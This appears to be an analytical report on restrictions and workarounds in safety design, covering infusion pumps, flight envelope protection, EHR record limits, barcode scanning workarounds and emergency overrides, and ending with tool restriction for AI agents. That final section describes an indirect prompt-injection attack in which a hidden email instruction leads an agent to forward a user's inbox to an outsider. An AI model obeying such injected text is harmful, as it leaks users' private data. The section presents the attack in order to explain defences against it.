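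Telling nurses to use the pump's drug library will not help if the drug they need is missing from it. Where the drug is listed, changing the pump's first screen may help more than a reminder. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, cite research in which Pinkney and colleagues recommend opening the library by default, so that nurses have to take an extra step to avoid it.

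### Whether patients are safer

The best-known controlled trial, published by Rothschild and colleagues in 2005, found that the pumps' safety software had no measurable effect on serious medication errors. The trial compared periods with the software on and off among heart surgery patients. According to PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, the pumps had no hard alerts, and nurses frequently overrode the soft ones. The pumps also could not give a bolus, a single dose delivered quickly, which was one reason nurses worked around the software.

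The trial is therefore evidence against soft limits that nurses can easily avoid. It provides little evidence about hard limits, which it did not test. Nuckols and colleagues later studied 20,000 bed-days in intensive care, half with conventional pumps and half with somewhat newer smart pumps. PSNet reports that the newer pumps still failed to prevent many avoidable injuries from intravenous drugs. Their libraries did not cover bolus doses either, and nurses could still use the pumps as conventional ones.

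An Australian hospital had better results in a study by Wiseman and colleagues, which Hall and colleagues describe. Errors in giving drugs fell from 16.6 to 8.1 per cent after pharmacists began adding notes to medication charts, then to 3.9 per cent after the hospital introduced smart pumps. The first fall was at least as large as the second and required no new pumps. The hospital also collected its last data more than two years after introducing the pumps, so other improvements may have contributed to the second fall. The Dutch guideline rates this study and the four others it includes on drug libraries as having a high risk of bias.

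The systematic review *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* concludes that smart pumps reduce but do not eliminate programming errors, and it recommends more use of hard limits. Hard limits are reasonable for doses that no patient could need. There is good evidence that they stop such entries, but the evidence that they reduce injuries on real wards is still weak.

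### Flight envelope protection

Pilots also enter values when they move a stick or control column, and on many modern airliners a computer checks those commands before moving the control surfaces. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Flight envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft inside that range, or discourages the pilot from leaving it.

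Airbus has used hard limits since the A320, which entered service in 1988. In normal operation, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can bank the aircraft no more than 67 degrees. Pulling the stick fully back will not stall the aircraft or subject it to more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The controls become heavier beyond 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further.

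The case for hard limits is that a pilot in an emergency has no time to judge where the limit is. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. Without the limit, a pilot may pull too gently and hit the mountain, or too hard and stall.

Supporters of soft limits reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should have the final say. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control near San Francisco in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, twice what an Airbus would allow. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everybody on board survived. A hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive, however, which weakens the example.

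Faulty sensors are a stronger objection to hard limits. In 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa A321. The computers calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and lowered the nose while the pilot was pulling back on the stick. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later disabled the protection by switching off part of the system that supplied the data. The crew could override even this hard limit, but they first had to work out what was wrong.

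Protection can also disappear when pilots need it. When ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 in 2009, the readings became unreliable and the flight computers withdrew the hard limit that prevents a stall. The crew raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had been able to enter a command that the computers would normally have blocked, as a nurse can with a pump in basic mode, but they had not chosen to give up the protection and may not have realised it was gone.

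No controlled study seems to have compared accident rates under hard and soft envelope limits. Accident records can't show which is safer, because crashes are too rare and Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in too many other ways. Researchers could have crews fly the same simulated aircraft under both kinds of limit, as Trbovich and colleagues did with nurses and pumps, but this would only test emergencies that someone had anticipated.

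## Restricting clinicians to one open patient record

Electronic health record systems often let clinicians keep several patients' records open at once. To prevent orders for the wrong patient, some hospitals allow only one. Clinicians can still enter any order, though they have to close one patient's record before opening another's. Wrong-patient orders are uncommon, but clinicians enter so many orders that researchers have been able to test whether the restriction prevents them.

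### Why one record seemed safer

Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe several patient mix-ups. In one, a clinician ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking his record, which was under the name "MC Jane Doe", for his mother's. In another, a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order.

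Interruptions could explain many such errors. For example, a doctor may be about to order a blood thinner for one patient when a nurse asks about another. The doctor switches to the second patient's record, answers, and then orders the blood thinner without switching back. Weatherford and colleagues cite research from 2013 that attributed most wrong-patient orders to interruptions. Clinicians in that research reported sometimes staying in the wrong record after switching. The argument for allowing only one open record was that clinicians would have no second record to stay in by mistake.

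The Joint Commission recommended a limit of one open record in 2015. In 2016 the US government's SAFER guide on patient identification, part of a series on the safe use of electronic health records, did the same. Both relied largely on expert opinion, and many hospitals did not comply. *A national survey assessing the number of records allowed open* found that, of 167 facilities whose software could open several records, 44.3 per cent allowed three or more. Hospitals' chief medical information officers said they had to balance safety against efficiency.

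### Counting wrong-patient orders

To test the limit, researchers needed to count wrong-patient orders without relying on clinicians to report their own errors. The retract-and-reorder measure uses the hospital's records to count how often a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes. For example, a doctor might order a chest X-ray for one patient at 10:00, cancel it at 10:03, and order it for another at 10:05.

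Researchers phoned clinicians soon after such events and found that 76 per cent of the events were real wrong-patient orders, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. At Montefiore, a large health system in New York, the measure identified 5,246 wrong-patient orders in one year, or 58 per 100,000 orders. One clinician in six placed at least one.

The measure counts only errors that clinicians notice and correct themselves. It omits errors that a pharmacist or nurse catches, and the most dangerous errors, which nobody catches before they reach the patient. It therefore counts near misses, and is useful for comparing two designs if clinicians notice about the same share of their errors with each.

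### The trial

The 2016 guide appeared while a trial of the limit was under way at Montefiore. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to two versions of the same software. One let 1,669 of them open a single record at a time, and the other let 1,687 open up to four. The trial ran from October 2015 to April 2017 in emergency, inpatient and outpatient care. The clinicians placed about 12.1 million orders for 543,490 patients.

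Adelman and colleagues grouped these orders into about 4.5 million sessions, each a series of orders by one clinician for one patient. They counted a session as an error if it contained at least one retract-and-reorder event. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the odds of an error were lower with the one-record limit.

| Setting | Errors per 100,000 sessions, one record allowed | Errors per 100,000 sessions, up to four allowed | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Sessions with only one record open, when four were allowed |
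|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90–1.20) | 66.2% |
| Emergency | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89–1.11) | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70–1.28) | 83.4% |

The limit made no significant difference to the error rate, either overall or in any setting. The confidence interval runs from a 10 per cent reduction in the odds of an error to a 20 per cent increase. The restricted group had a slightly higher overall rate, but this is probably not a sign of harm, since the two groups had nearly the same rate within each setting. The restricted clinicians may have done a little more of their ordering in hospital, where errors are more common than in outpatient clinics.

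An earlier study with a weaker design had a similar result. *Effect of number of open charts* (Kannampallil, Manning and colleagues, 2018) followed an emergency department from 2010 to 2016 as it lowered the maximum number of open records from four to two and later raised it again. The rate of intercepted wrong-patient medication orders did not change significantly after either change.

### The limit and the cause of the errors

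Clinicians who could open up to four records had only one open in 66.2 per cent of their sessions, and in those sessions they worked in the same way as clinicians restricted to one. Adelman and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the trial's power to show whether having fewer records open makes orders safer.

A rough calculation shows how much the trial can rule out. Let k be the number of times riskier a session becomes when several records are open, and assume that the sessions are otherwise alike. Errors are rare enough to treat the odds ratio as a ratio of error rates. The restricted group's rate divided by the unrestricted group's should then be

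1/(0.662 + 0.338k).

If having several records open doubled the risk, the ratio would be about 0.75, well outside the confidence interval. The interval's lower end, 0.90, corresponds to an increase in risk of about a third. An increase of a fifth would give a ratio of about 0.94, too small an effect to distinguish from no effect in this trial. The emergency department figure is nearly the same, even though clinicians there had several records open in most sessions. False alarms in the retract-and-reorder measure would make somewhat larger increases possible, but a large effect still looks unlikely.

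The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of the policy than about the cause of the errors. A hospital deciding whether to impose the limit needs to know its effect across all clinicians, including the many who would have had only one record open anyway. The trial is strong evidence that Montefiore would have gained little from the limit, but it does not show that the number of open records has no effect on risk. *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable*, from AHRQ, the US government agency that funded the research, quotes Adelman as saying that having several records open does not increase wrong-patient orders, which goes further than the trial's published conclusion.

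Comparing sessions with different numbers of open records would not settle the question either, because clinicians tend to open more when they are busy. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) found that each additional open workspace in an emergency department was associated with 6 per cent higher odds of a wrong-patient order. A workspace could be another patient's record or more information about the same patient. Salmasian and colleagues warn against treating the association as causal, since it may reflect multitasking.

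The limit may also have failed because it did not remove the dangerous action, whereas an order screen without daily methotrexate removes the dangerous order. With only one record allowed open, the interrupted doctor can still close the first patient's record, open the second to answer the nurse's question, and then enter the blood thinner there, for the wrong patient. Having to close and reopen records may remind some people which record they are in, but it may also give them more time to forget what they were doing.

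### What clinicians did instead

After the trial, Southern, Applebaum and colleagues surveyed the 2,860 participating clinicians who were still at their institutions about the version they had used. *Clinician Experience of Electronic Health Record Configurations Displaying 1 vs 4 Records* (2019) analyses 1,137 of the 1,236 replies, leaving out clinicians who did not know which version they had.

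| Clinicians who agreed | One record allowed | Up to four allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with their version | 42.7% | 96.2% |
| Rated it as efficient | 36.4% | 93.3% |
| Could place orders easily and efficiently | 48.7% | 85.5% |
| Could easily finish their work during the shift | 32.0% | 77.6% |

Fewer than half of the eligible clinicians replied, and those who resented the limit may have been more likely to reply, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. The clinicians' views on efficiency are harder to interpret. Activity logs from 2,556 clinicians showed no significant difference in how long the two groups actively used the system, with both averaging just under two hours a day. The limit may have annoyed clinicians without slowing them down much, or it may have led them to do some of their work away from the computer.

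The survey's written comments suggest that some clinicians worked around the limit. They described using colleagues' log-ins, opening the system on several computers, keeping paper notes, copying text between records and giving orders verbally. Clinicians with the limit also reported forgotten or delayed tasks, abandoned orders, and notes that were wrong or missing. Southern and colleagues do not say how many people reported each problem, so the comments don't show how often these things happened.

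Some of these workarounds could create the errors the limit was meant to prevent. A clinician with two patients' records open on two computers can still confuse them, and text copied from one record to another may describe the wrong person. When a clinician places an order under a colleague's log-in, the system also records the colleague as having placed it.

Verbal orders could also distort the trial's results. If a doctor gives an order verbally and somebody else enters it for the wrong patient, the error counts against the person who typed it, who may have been in the other group. If the doctor then corrects it personally, the error is not counted, because the measure includes only orders that the same clinician placed, cancelled and reordered. Nobody knows how many errors were missed or attributed to the wrong group.

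The trial may also understate how disruptive the limit would be if it applied to all clinicians. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2016), excluded clinicians whose work required access to several records at once. The limit would wrongly block these clinicians most often. A national rule would either make their work harder or have to exempt them.

### Withdrawing the advice

The limit remained an official recommendation for years after the trial, although the best available evidence did not support it. From 2022, hospitals in a federal payment programme had to assess their compliance with the SAFER guides every year, including the patient-identification guide, which still recommended the limit. They did not have to follow every recommendation.

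For the 2024 revision, Weatherford and colleagues searched for research published since the previous edition, found 896 papers and kept 148 after screening. They deleted the one-record recommendation because the trial and several less rigorous studies had found no reduction in wrong-patient errors. They also cited the workarounds and clinicians' frustration. The new guide does not require hospitals to allow several open records.

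Adelman co-wrote the revision, was the trial's lead author, and developed the retract-and-reorder measure, so the reviewers were partly assessing their own work. The decision is still reasonable. Under the decision rule above, a restriction that prevents no errors isn't worth even a small drawback, and clinicians could readily describe this one's drawbacks.

The revised guide also grades its recommendations. "Strong" means studies have shown improvements with the practice, while "medium" means the practice rests on common sense, expert opinion or reports of harm without it. Under this system, the old limit would probably have been graded "medium" in 2016, and hospitals could have seen that the idea was plausible but had not been properly tested.

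### Showing the patient's photograph

The same revision added a separate recommendation, graded as strong, to display the patient's photograph throughout the electronic record. The 2016 guide had only listed a recent photograph among the details a screen might show.

Showing the patient's photograph at the top of the screen leaves every option available. The doctor in the earlier example can still order the blood thinner in the wrong record, but sees the wrong face while doing so. The photograph doesn't block legitimate orders or need to be dismissed, so the doctor has little reason to work around it.

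Salmasian and colleagues studied the display of patient photographs in a Boston emergency department that encouraged staff to take them at registration. They analysed about 2.56 million orders from July 2017 to June 2019, of which 23.3 per cent were for patients whose photograph was displayed. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 per 100,000 without one. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an event were 43 per cent lower with a photograph (odds ratio 0.57, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.52 to 0.61).

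However, the photographs were not assigned at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. Clinicians made fewer wrong-patient orders for these patients, so this imbalance would make photographs look less effective than they are. Other imbalances may make them look more effective, and the change in errors over time gives some reason to suspect this. The share of orders with a photograph rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month during the campaign. If photographs accounted for the whole difference of 53 events per 100,000 orders, the department's overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 each month. The reported fall was only 0.19, so photographs may have caused only part of the difference.

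Another observational study, of children in hospital, found a similar association. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) report that the odds of an event were 40 per cent lower when the record contained a photograph.

| | One-record limit | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence with published figures | Randomised trial | Observational studies |
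| Odds of a wrong-patient event | 3 per cent higher, not significant | 40 to 43 per cent lower |
| Effect on the clinician's options | Blocks a second open record | None |
| Main practical difficulty | Workarounds and lost convenience | Obtaining a photograph of every patient |

A randomised trial of photographs has since supported the observational results. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors* lists 10,426 participants in four groups. One group saw no photograph, and the others saw one in a banner at the top of the screen, in a pop-up that asked them to confirm the patient's identity, or in both. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* reports that all three ways of showing the photograph significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner worked about as well as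 the pop-up, and using both was not significantly better than using the banner alone. AHRQ does not give the size of the reductions, so it is unclear whether they were as large as in the observational studies.

Photographs can help only if the hospital has them. Even in the last four months of the Boston study, only 46 per cent of emergency orders were for patients with a photograph on display. The equipment was cheap, at less than $1,600 for six handheld devices and accessories, but very ill patients may be unable to agree to a photograph. If the clinician has never met the patient, a photograph can reveal an obvious mismatch, such as a newborn's record opened in place of his mother's, but not a mix-up between two patients of similar age and appearance.

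## How people work around restrictions

Clinicians limited to one open record reported using colleagues' log-ins, and nurses can bypass an infusion pump's dose limits by leaving its drug library. People use workarounds like these because the intended route to a goal is blocked or slow. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025), a study of nurses at two Australian hospitals, adds that people work around barriers that they only believe exist.

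A workaround is deliberate, unlike a slip or a mistake. A nurse who skips scanning a patient's wristband to let the patient sleep is using a workaround, while one who forgets to scan it has had a lapse. A workaround also differs from sabotage, which is meant to cause harm or bring dishonest gain. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. A doctor who borrows a colleague's password to read a chart is also using someone else's credentials, but is trying to treat the patient.

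Most workarounds deliberately break a rule, which makes them violations in HSE's sense, though some only depart from what the designer intended. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and Jaspers, 2017) quotes a definition of workarounds as "informal temporary practices", but many are not temporary. Koppel, Smith and colleagues found that staff often learn them as correct practice.

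### What the user changes

People can work around a restriction by entering different data, using another identity, working through another channel, or reordering or skipping steps. Each kind of workaround leaves a different trace, which matters to anyone who later investigates an accident. The examples below come from Koppel, Smith and colleagues and from an earlier study of barcode scanning, *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008).

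| What changes | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The software will not end a session until the doctor orders a blood thinner, even for a patient already taking one. The doctor orders a second dose, leaves, then logs in again to cancel it. | It briefly contains a dangerous order that nobody wants |
| Identity | A whole unit shares one password, taped to the device | It does not show who acted |
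| Channel | A doctor cannot find a drug on the hospital's list and types the order in a free-text box | The order is where colleagues may not look |
| Order of steps | A nurse records a drug as given before the patient swallows it | It shows a dose the patient may never take |

A workaround can be unsafe even when the person using it means well. In one case, a doctor entered a free-text order so that a patient would get the right drug, but nobody saw the order, and the patient lost half his stomach.

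### Scanning drugs at the bedside

Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband. Software compares them with the patient's orders to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The check is a soft stop. If something doesn't match, the nurse gets an alert and can either correct the problem or override the alert and enter a reason. Nurses can also override the scanner when a barcode won't scan.

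Koppel and colleagues studied these systems at five American hospitals from 2003 to 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed 29 of them along with pharmacists and managers, attended staff meetings and took part in one hospital's analysis of how giving a drug could go wrong. They also examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals, covering about 308,000 doses.

A study of barcode scanning for hospital drugs identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, the nurse or doctor left out a step; in one, they recorded a dose too early or too late; and in seven, they did something the procedure did not allow. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes to doorframes, carts and clipboards, or wore them on their sleeves, so they could scan a copy without going to the bedside. Others carried several patients' drugs at once, scanned one package repeatedly instead of scanning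 each one, or muted the alarm to avoid disturbing patients.

The researchers linked these practices to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms. Some drug barcodes would not scan because somebody had covered them with a label reminding nurses to scan. The pharmacy might send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet.

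Nurses overrode the scanner for 10.3 per cent of doses and 4.2 per cent of patient identifications. These rates do not measure how common workarounds were. The designers provided the override, and a nurse may have a good reason to use it, such as a wristband hidden under a sterile drape. A nurse who scans a copy of the wristband, however, leaves the same log entry as one who scans the wristband itself, so the workarounds most likely to hide a wrong-patient error are among the hardest to find in the logs.

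Nurses who skip the scan give up some protection. Over a year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to switch to a different drug or patient, nearly four for every thousand doses and identifications. Nurses might have noticed some of these errors without the alert, and the study did not measure harm to patients.

### Workarounds and medication errors

van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, had observers watch nurses in Dutch hospitals give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. The observers saw workarounds in 66 per cent of cases. Most often, nurses scanned nothing at all (36 per cent) or did not scan the patient because there was no wristband (28 per cent). The odds of a medication error were about three times as high when there was a workaround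 (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

This does not mean that workarounds tripled the number of errors. About 78 per cent of the errors were omissions, in which the patient did not receive an ordered drug. A scanner checks only the drugs that a nurse scans, so it cannot by itself detect an omission. Only about 14 per cent were unordered drugs or wrong doses, which scanning is better suited to detect. Nurses who ignore the device may also miss its list of drugs that are due, which would explain some of the omissions. But rushed nurses are likely both to skip scans and to forget doses, even if neither causes the other.

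Differences by time of day give some support to this second explanation. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* analysed the same 5,793 doses and found workarounds in a slightly lower share of them, 62.7 per cent. The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high on the 6 to 10 p.m. round as on the morning round. If evening staff are busier or fewer, that may lead to more errors as well as more workarounds.

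Newer observations suggest hospitals still have this problem. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study by Mulac and colleagues, who watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs and saw deviations from the scanning policy in more than half of their observations.

The evidence that scanning prevents errors is also only modest. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* found that the share of doses with an error fell from 19.5 to 15.8 per cent after a Dutch university hospital introduced scanning together with automatically packed single doses. The study had no control group. A 2025 review by Tan, Bingham and Tong found weak to moderate evidence that scanning reduces certain types of error. Such studies measure scanning as nurses actually use it, so it might prevent more errors if nurses always did the full check.

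### Passwords and timeouts

Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, and spoke to 19 security experts, IT staff and managers, to find out why clinicians work around computer security. They found passwords on sticky notes all over medical devices. Some emergency departments had written the code for a locked supply room on its door so that nobody would forget it when a patient urgently needed something. At one hospital, staff put polystyrene cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everybody's keyboard to stop them from being logged out.

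These rules take up a lot of clinicians' time. One doctor's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging back in.

Even a rule that seems obviously right can lead to workarounds. Nurses at one hospital take patients to an operating theatre two minutes away and must record the arrival time to the minute. On paper, they wrote the current time plus two minutes before setting off. The electronic record does not accept future times, probably to keep records accurate. So the nurses now stay logged in, switch off the monitor and enter the time when they return, which leaves the patient's record open on an unattended computer.

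In nearly all these cases, clinicians were trying to get their work done. Koppel and colleagues likewise judged that none of the barcode workarounds was malicious. Someone stealing data would be unlikely to tell a researcher, and the fieldwork did not count how often each workaround occurred, so it cannot show what share are harmless in intent. But the researchers also watched clinicians at work, and the obstacles they describe would slow down anyone.

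Other people can misuse a workaround that someone adopted for good reasons. For example, a password taped to a device also lets in a dishonest technician or a curious visitor. In the decision rule above, K, the extra harm from a detour, should include the harm other people might do by using the same workaround.

### Relying on the interface to catch errors

People can also trust a safety check too much. In one of the 15 types of workaround in the barcode study, nurses scanned a drug without reading its label and relied on the alarm to catch any problem. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

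Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student used a simulated system to prescribe for nine invented patients, from lists of three or eight drugs. Each list contained one drug that would harm the patient. In three cases there were no alerts, in three an alert correctly identified the harmful drug, and in three the system gave no warning about the harmful drug but warned against a safe one. The students could look up any drug in a built-in reference. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check.

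| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the student missed the harmful drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Cases in which the student left out the safe drug being tested | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, but students did much worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts. In nearly two-thirds of the cases with wrong alerts, they refused a safe drug, even though checking the reference would have shown that the alert was wrong. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a significant difference.

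These figures also show how accurate the alerts would need to be. Suppose they are right in a share q of cases and wrong in the rest, and students trust them equally throughout. Students would then miss fewer harmful drugs than with no alerts if

8.3q + 77.8(1 − q) < 49.1,

which is true when q is above about 0.41. Even fairly poor alerts could therefore reduce the number of missed errors. But at that level of accuracy students would also leave out the safe drug in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 7.4 per cent without alerts.

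The experiment may overstate the effect of a missing alert, because every case without the right alert also had a false one. Students who had dealt with one apparent problem may have stopped looking for another. The students were also inexperienced, and few had any training in electronic prescribing.

Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

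Removing options could plausibly have the same effect, although neither experiment did so. A doctor who is used to a screen that lists only suitable drugs may assume everything on it is safe. If the software leaves a dangerous drug on the list because an allergy is missing from the record, the doctor has less reason to check. Someone who works around a restriction at least knows the check is missing and can take extra care.

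### Violations or evidence of a bad design

A hospital can treat a workaround as a violation to suppress or as evidence that the restriction is wrong. Debono and colleagues connect the first view with Safety-I, a school of safety management that aims to reduce departures from procedure, and the second with Safety-II, which studies how people adapt successfully when conditions vary. They think hospitals mostly follow Safety-I.

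Relias Media's *Staff Workarounds Pose Medication Error Risk* describes a health system whose logs contained many scans of the wrong patient. Investigators found that nurses were doing this on purpose, although it had looked like carelessness. Clearing the previous patient from the scanner took so many clicks that it was faster to leave the old details in place. The slow software was at fault, and reprimanding the nurses would not have fixed it.

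Hospitals have had some success changing behaviour directly. AHRQ PSNet summarises a project that gave nurses on five wards feedback to increase scanning. The scanning rate rose from 15 to 38 per cent over 18 weeks, against a target of 95 per cent, and all the improvement came in the first six weeks. Some nurses could evidently have scanned more than they did, but most doses still went unscanned with feedback alone.

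Sometimes nurses cannot follow one safety rule without breaking another. The hospitals that Debono and colleagues studied required nurses to take the computer cart to the bedside and check the patient's identity against the record. Nurses often left the cart outside the room if the patient had an infection that it could spread. They knew this made a drug error more likely, so they added checks of their own. Some had a colleague stand at the door and read out the record. Others took in a printed copy and threw it away inside the room. Forcing nurses to bring in the cart would reduce the risk of a drug error but increase the risk of spreading infection.

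Other workarounds are harder to defend. Some nurses marked overdue drugs as "delayed" to clear the alert, which could hide a late dose from their colleagues. How the alerts were displayed probably contributed. At one hospital, the overdue alert appeared beside the patient's name on the ward list, where colleagues could see whose patient it was, and nurses took it as a sign of personal failure. At the other, it appeared only inside the patient's own record, and nurses generally saw it as a reminder. The second hospital also shared patients among a team of nurses, so the display may not explain all of the difference.

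The two views are compatible, because a workaround can be dangerous and still reveal a fault in the design. Copies of wristband barcodes defeat the check completely, so a hospital should remove them at once. It should also replace the carts that don't fit into the rooms, or nurses will have the same reason to make new copies.

Punishment also makes workarounds harder to find. Nurses lowered their voices when they talked to Debono and colleagues about workarounds, and used words such as "naughty" and "dodgy". *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, mentions a study in which nurses worked around the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory suggests that hospitals should report even workarounds that prevent harm, so that others can learn from them.

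Workarounds may be inevitable when hospitals standardise care, as Debono and colleagues conclude, but they need not be common or dangerous. *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care* examined a barcode system tailored to care homes and found that staff accepted it well, with little evidence of unsafe workarounds.

### Emergency overrides

An emergency override lets a user pass a block without anyone else's approval when waiting could harm somebody. Hospitals often call this "breaking the glass". Suppose an unconscious patient arrives and the doctor on duty doesn't have permission to open the patient's record. The system shows a warning that access is exceptional and requires a reason, then opens the record and logs the doctor's name, the time and the reason. Somebody later reviews the entry. The override works like a soft stop, except that the prospect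 of review is supposed to deter people from using it without a good reason.

An emergency override reduces the harm from blocking a correct action (B in the decision rule). It can also protect staff who would otherwise have to break a rule. Nurses in Debono and colleagues' study felt torn when a drug order had expired and no doctor was available, because they wanted to give the patient a needed drug but also to protect themselves from professional consequences. An official override would let them give the drug openly and have a doctor review the decision.

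The evidence for emergency overrides is mostly indirect. Clinicians in Strom and Schinnar's trial rarely used the narrow, inconvenient override, but it did not prevent the delays that ended the trial.

The barcode study gives a better idea of what review can achieve, although scanner overrides are for everyday problems as well as emergencies. Staff met regularly to discuss the logged overrides. Battery failures were among the recorded reasons, and one group of hospitals eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines. But for about three-quarters of the overridden doses, the log recorded only a general scanning failure, not whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. Koppel and colleagues did not test whether reviewing the logs deterred misuse.

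Reviewing overrides becomes impractical when people use them routinely. The four hospitals logged nearly 32,000 medication overrides in one month. Reading them at one minute each would take about 530 hours, roughly the monthly work of three full-time employees. Review is also a weaker deterrent when nurses override the scanner several times a shift, because they have little reason to expect questions about any particular case. Shared log-ins weaken it further, since the reviewer may question the wrong person.

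A hospital with a high rate of overrides should therefore look for the cause before blaming staff. If most overrides come from torn barcodes and flat batteries, fixing those will prevent more overrides than asking nurses for longer explanations. Once overrides are rare again, a reviewer has time to investigate each one.

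## Withholding tools from AI agents

An AI agent acts only through the program that carries out its requests, so whoever controls that program can, in principle, withhold an action completely, whereas a nurse can get around a block by leaving the drug library or borrowing a colleague's password. The program can also offer the agent different actions at each step.

Developers withhold tools from AI agents partly to guard against indirect prompt injection, a threat that hardly arises in hospitals. In this attack, a stranger hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, and the agent reads it and carries it out. The attack can work because language models do not reliably separate text they should work on from instructions they should follow. Most experiments on withholding tools measure how often these attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

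### What an agent receives at each step

*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) explains that at each step, the surrounding program sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. Developers call a tool's inputs, such as a recipient and a message, its arguments. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the surrounding program must also set each tool's permissions and determine when a person must approve a risky action.

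A developer can remove an option in four places:

- **The tool list.** The program leaves out the tool's description.
- **The argument format.** The tool stays but accepts fewer values. An email tool could offer a choice of three colleagues instead of a blank space for the recipient.
- **The screen.** An agent that operates ordinary applications chooses among buttons and boxes, and the program can strike some of them out.
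- **The permission check.** A check between the model and the tool refuses a forbidden request after the model has made it.

Only the permission check enforces limits on an agent's use of tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that common software for building agents treats showing an agent a tool as authorising its use. The paper's audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit found that all three let developers choose an agent's tools but, by default, do not check each call and its arguments again before running it. An agent allowed to issue refunds could therefore refund the wrong customer unless the developer adds a check.

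Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its current task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends this rule to how much of a tool's output reaches the model and how much authority an agent can pass to a helper agent.

### An agent that summarises an inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email, and the agent has tools to search, read and send mail. One email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this attack as an example.

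The agent searches for unread messages and reads them. The model's next input contains both the user's request and the attacker's instruction. Many models will ignore the attacker's instruction and write the summary. If the model follows the instruction, it requests the send tool with the attacker's address, and the program sends the inbox. The agent may still write a good summary, so the user notices nothing.

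If the developer withholds the send tool and the model requests it anyway, the program returns an error and sends nothing, however persuasive the attacker's email was. Writing a summary doesn't require sending anything, so withholding the tool doesn't prevent the model from doing its task, and B in the decision rule is zero.

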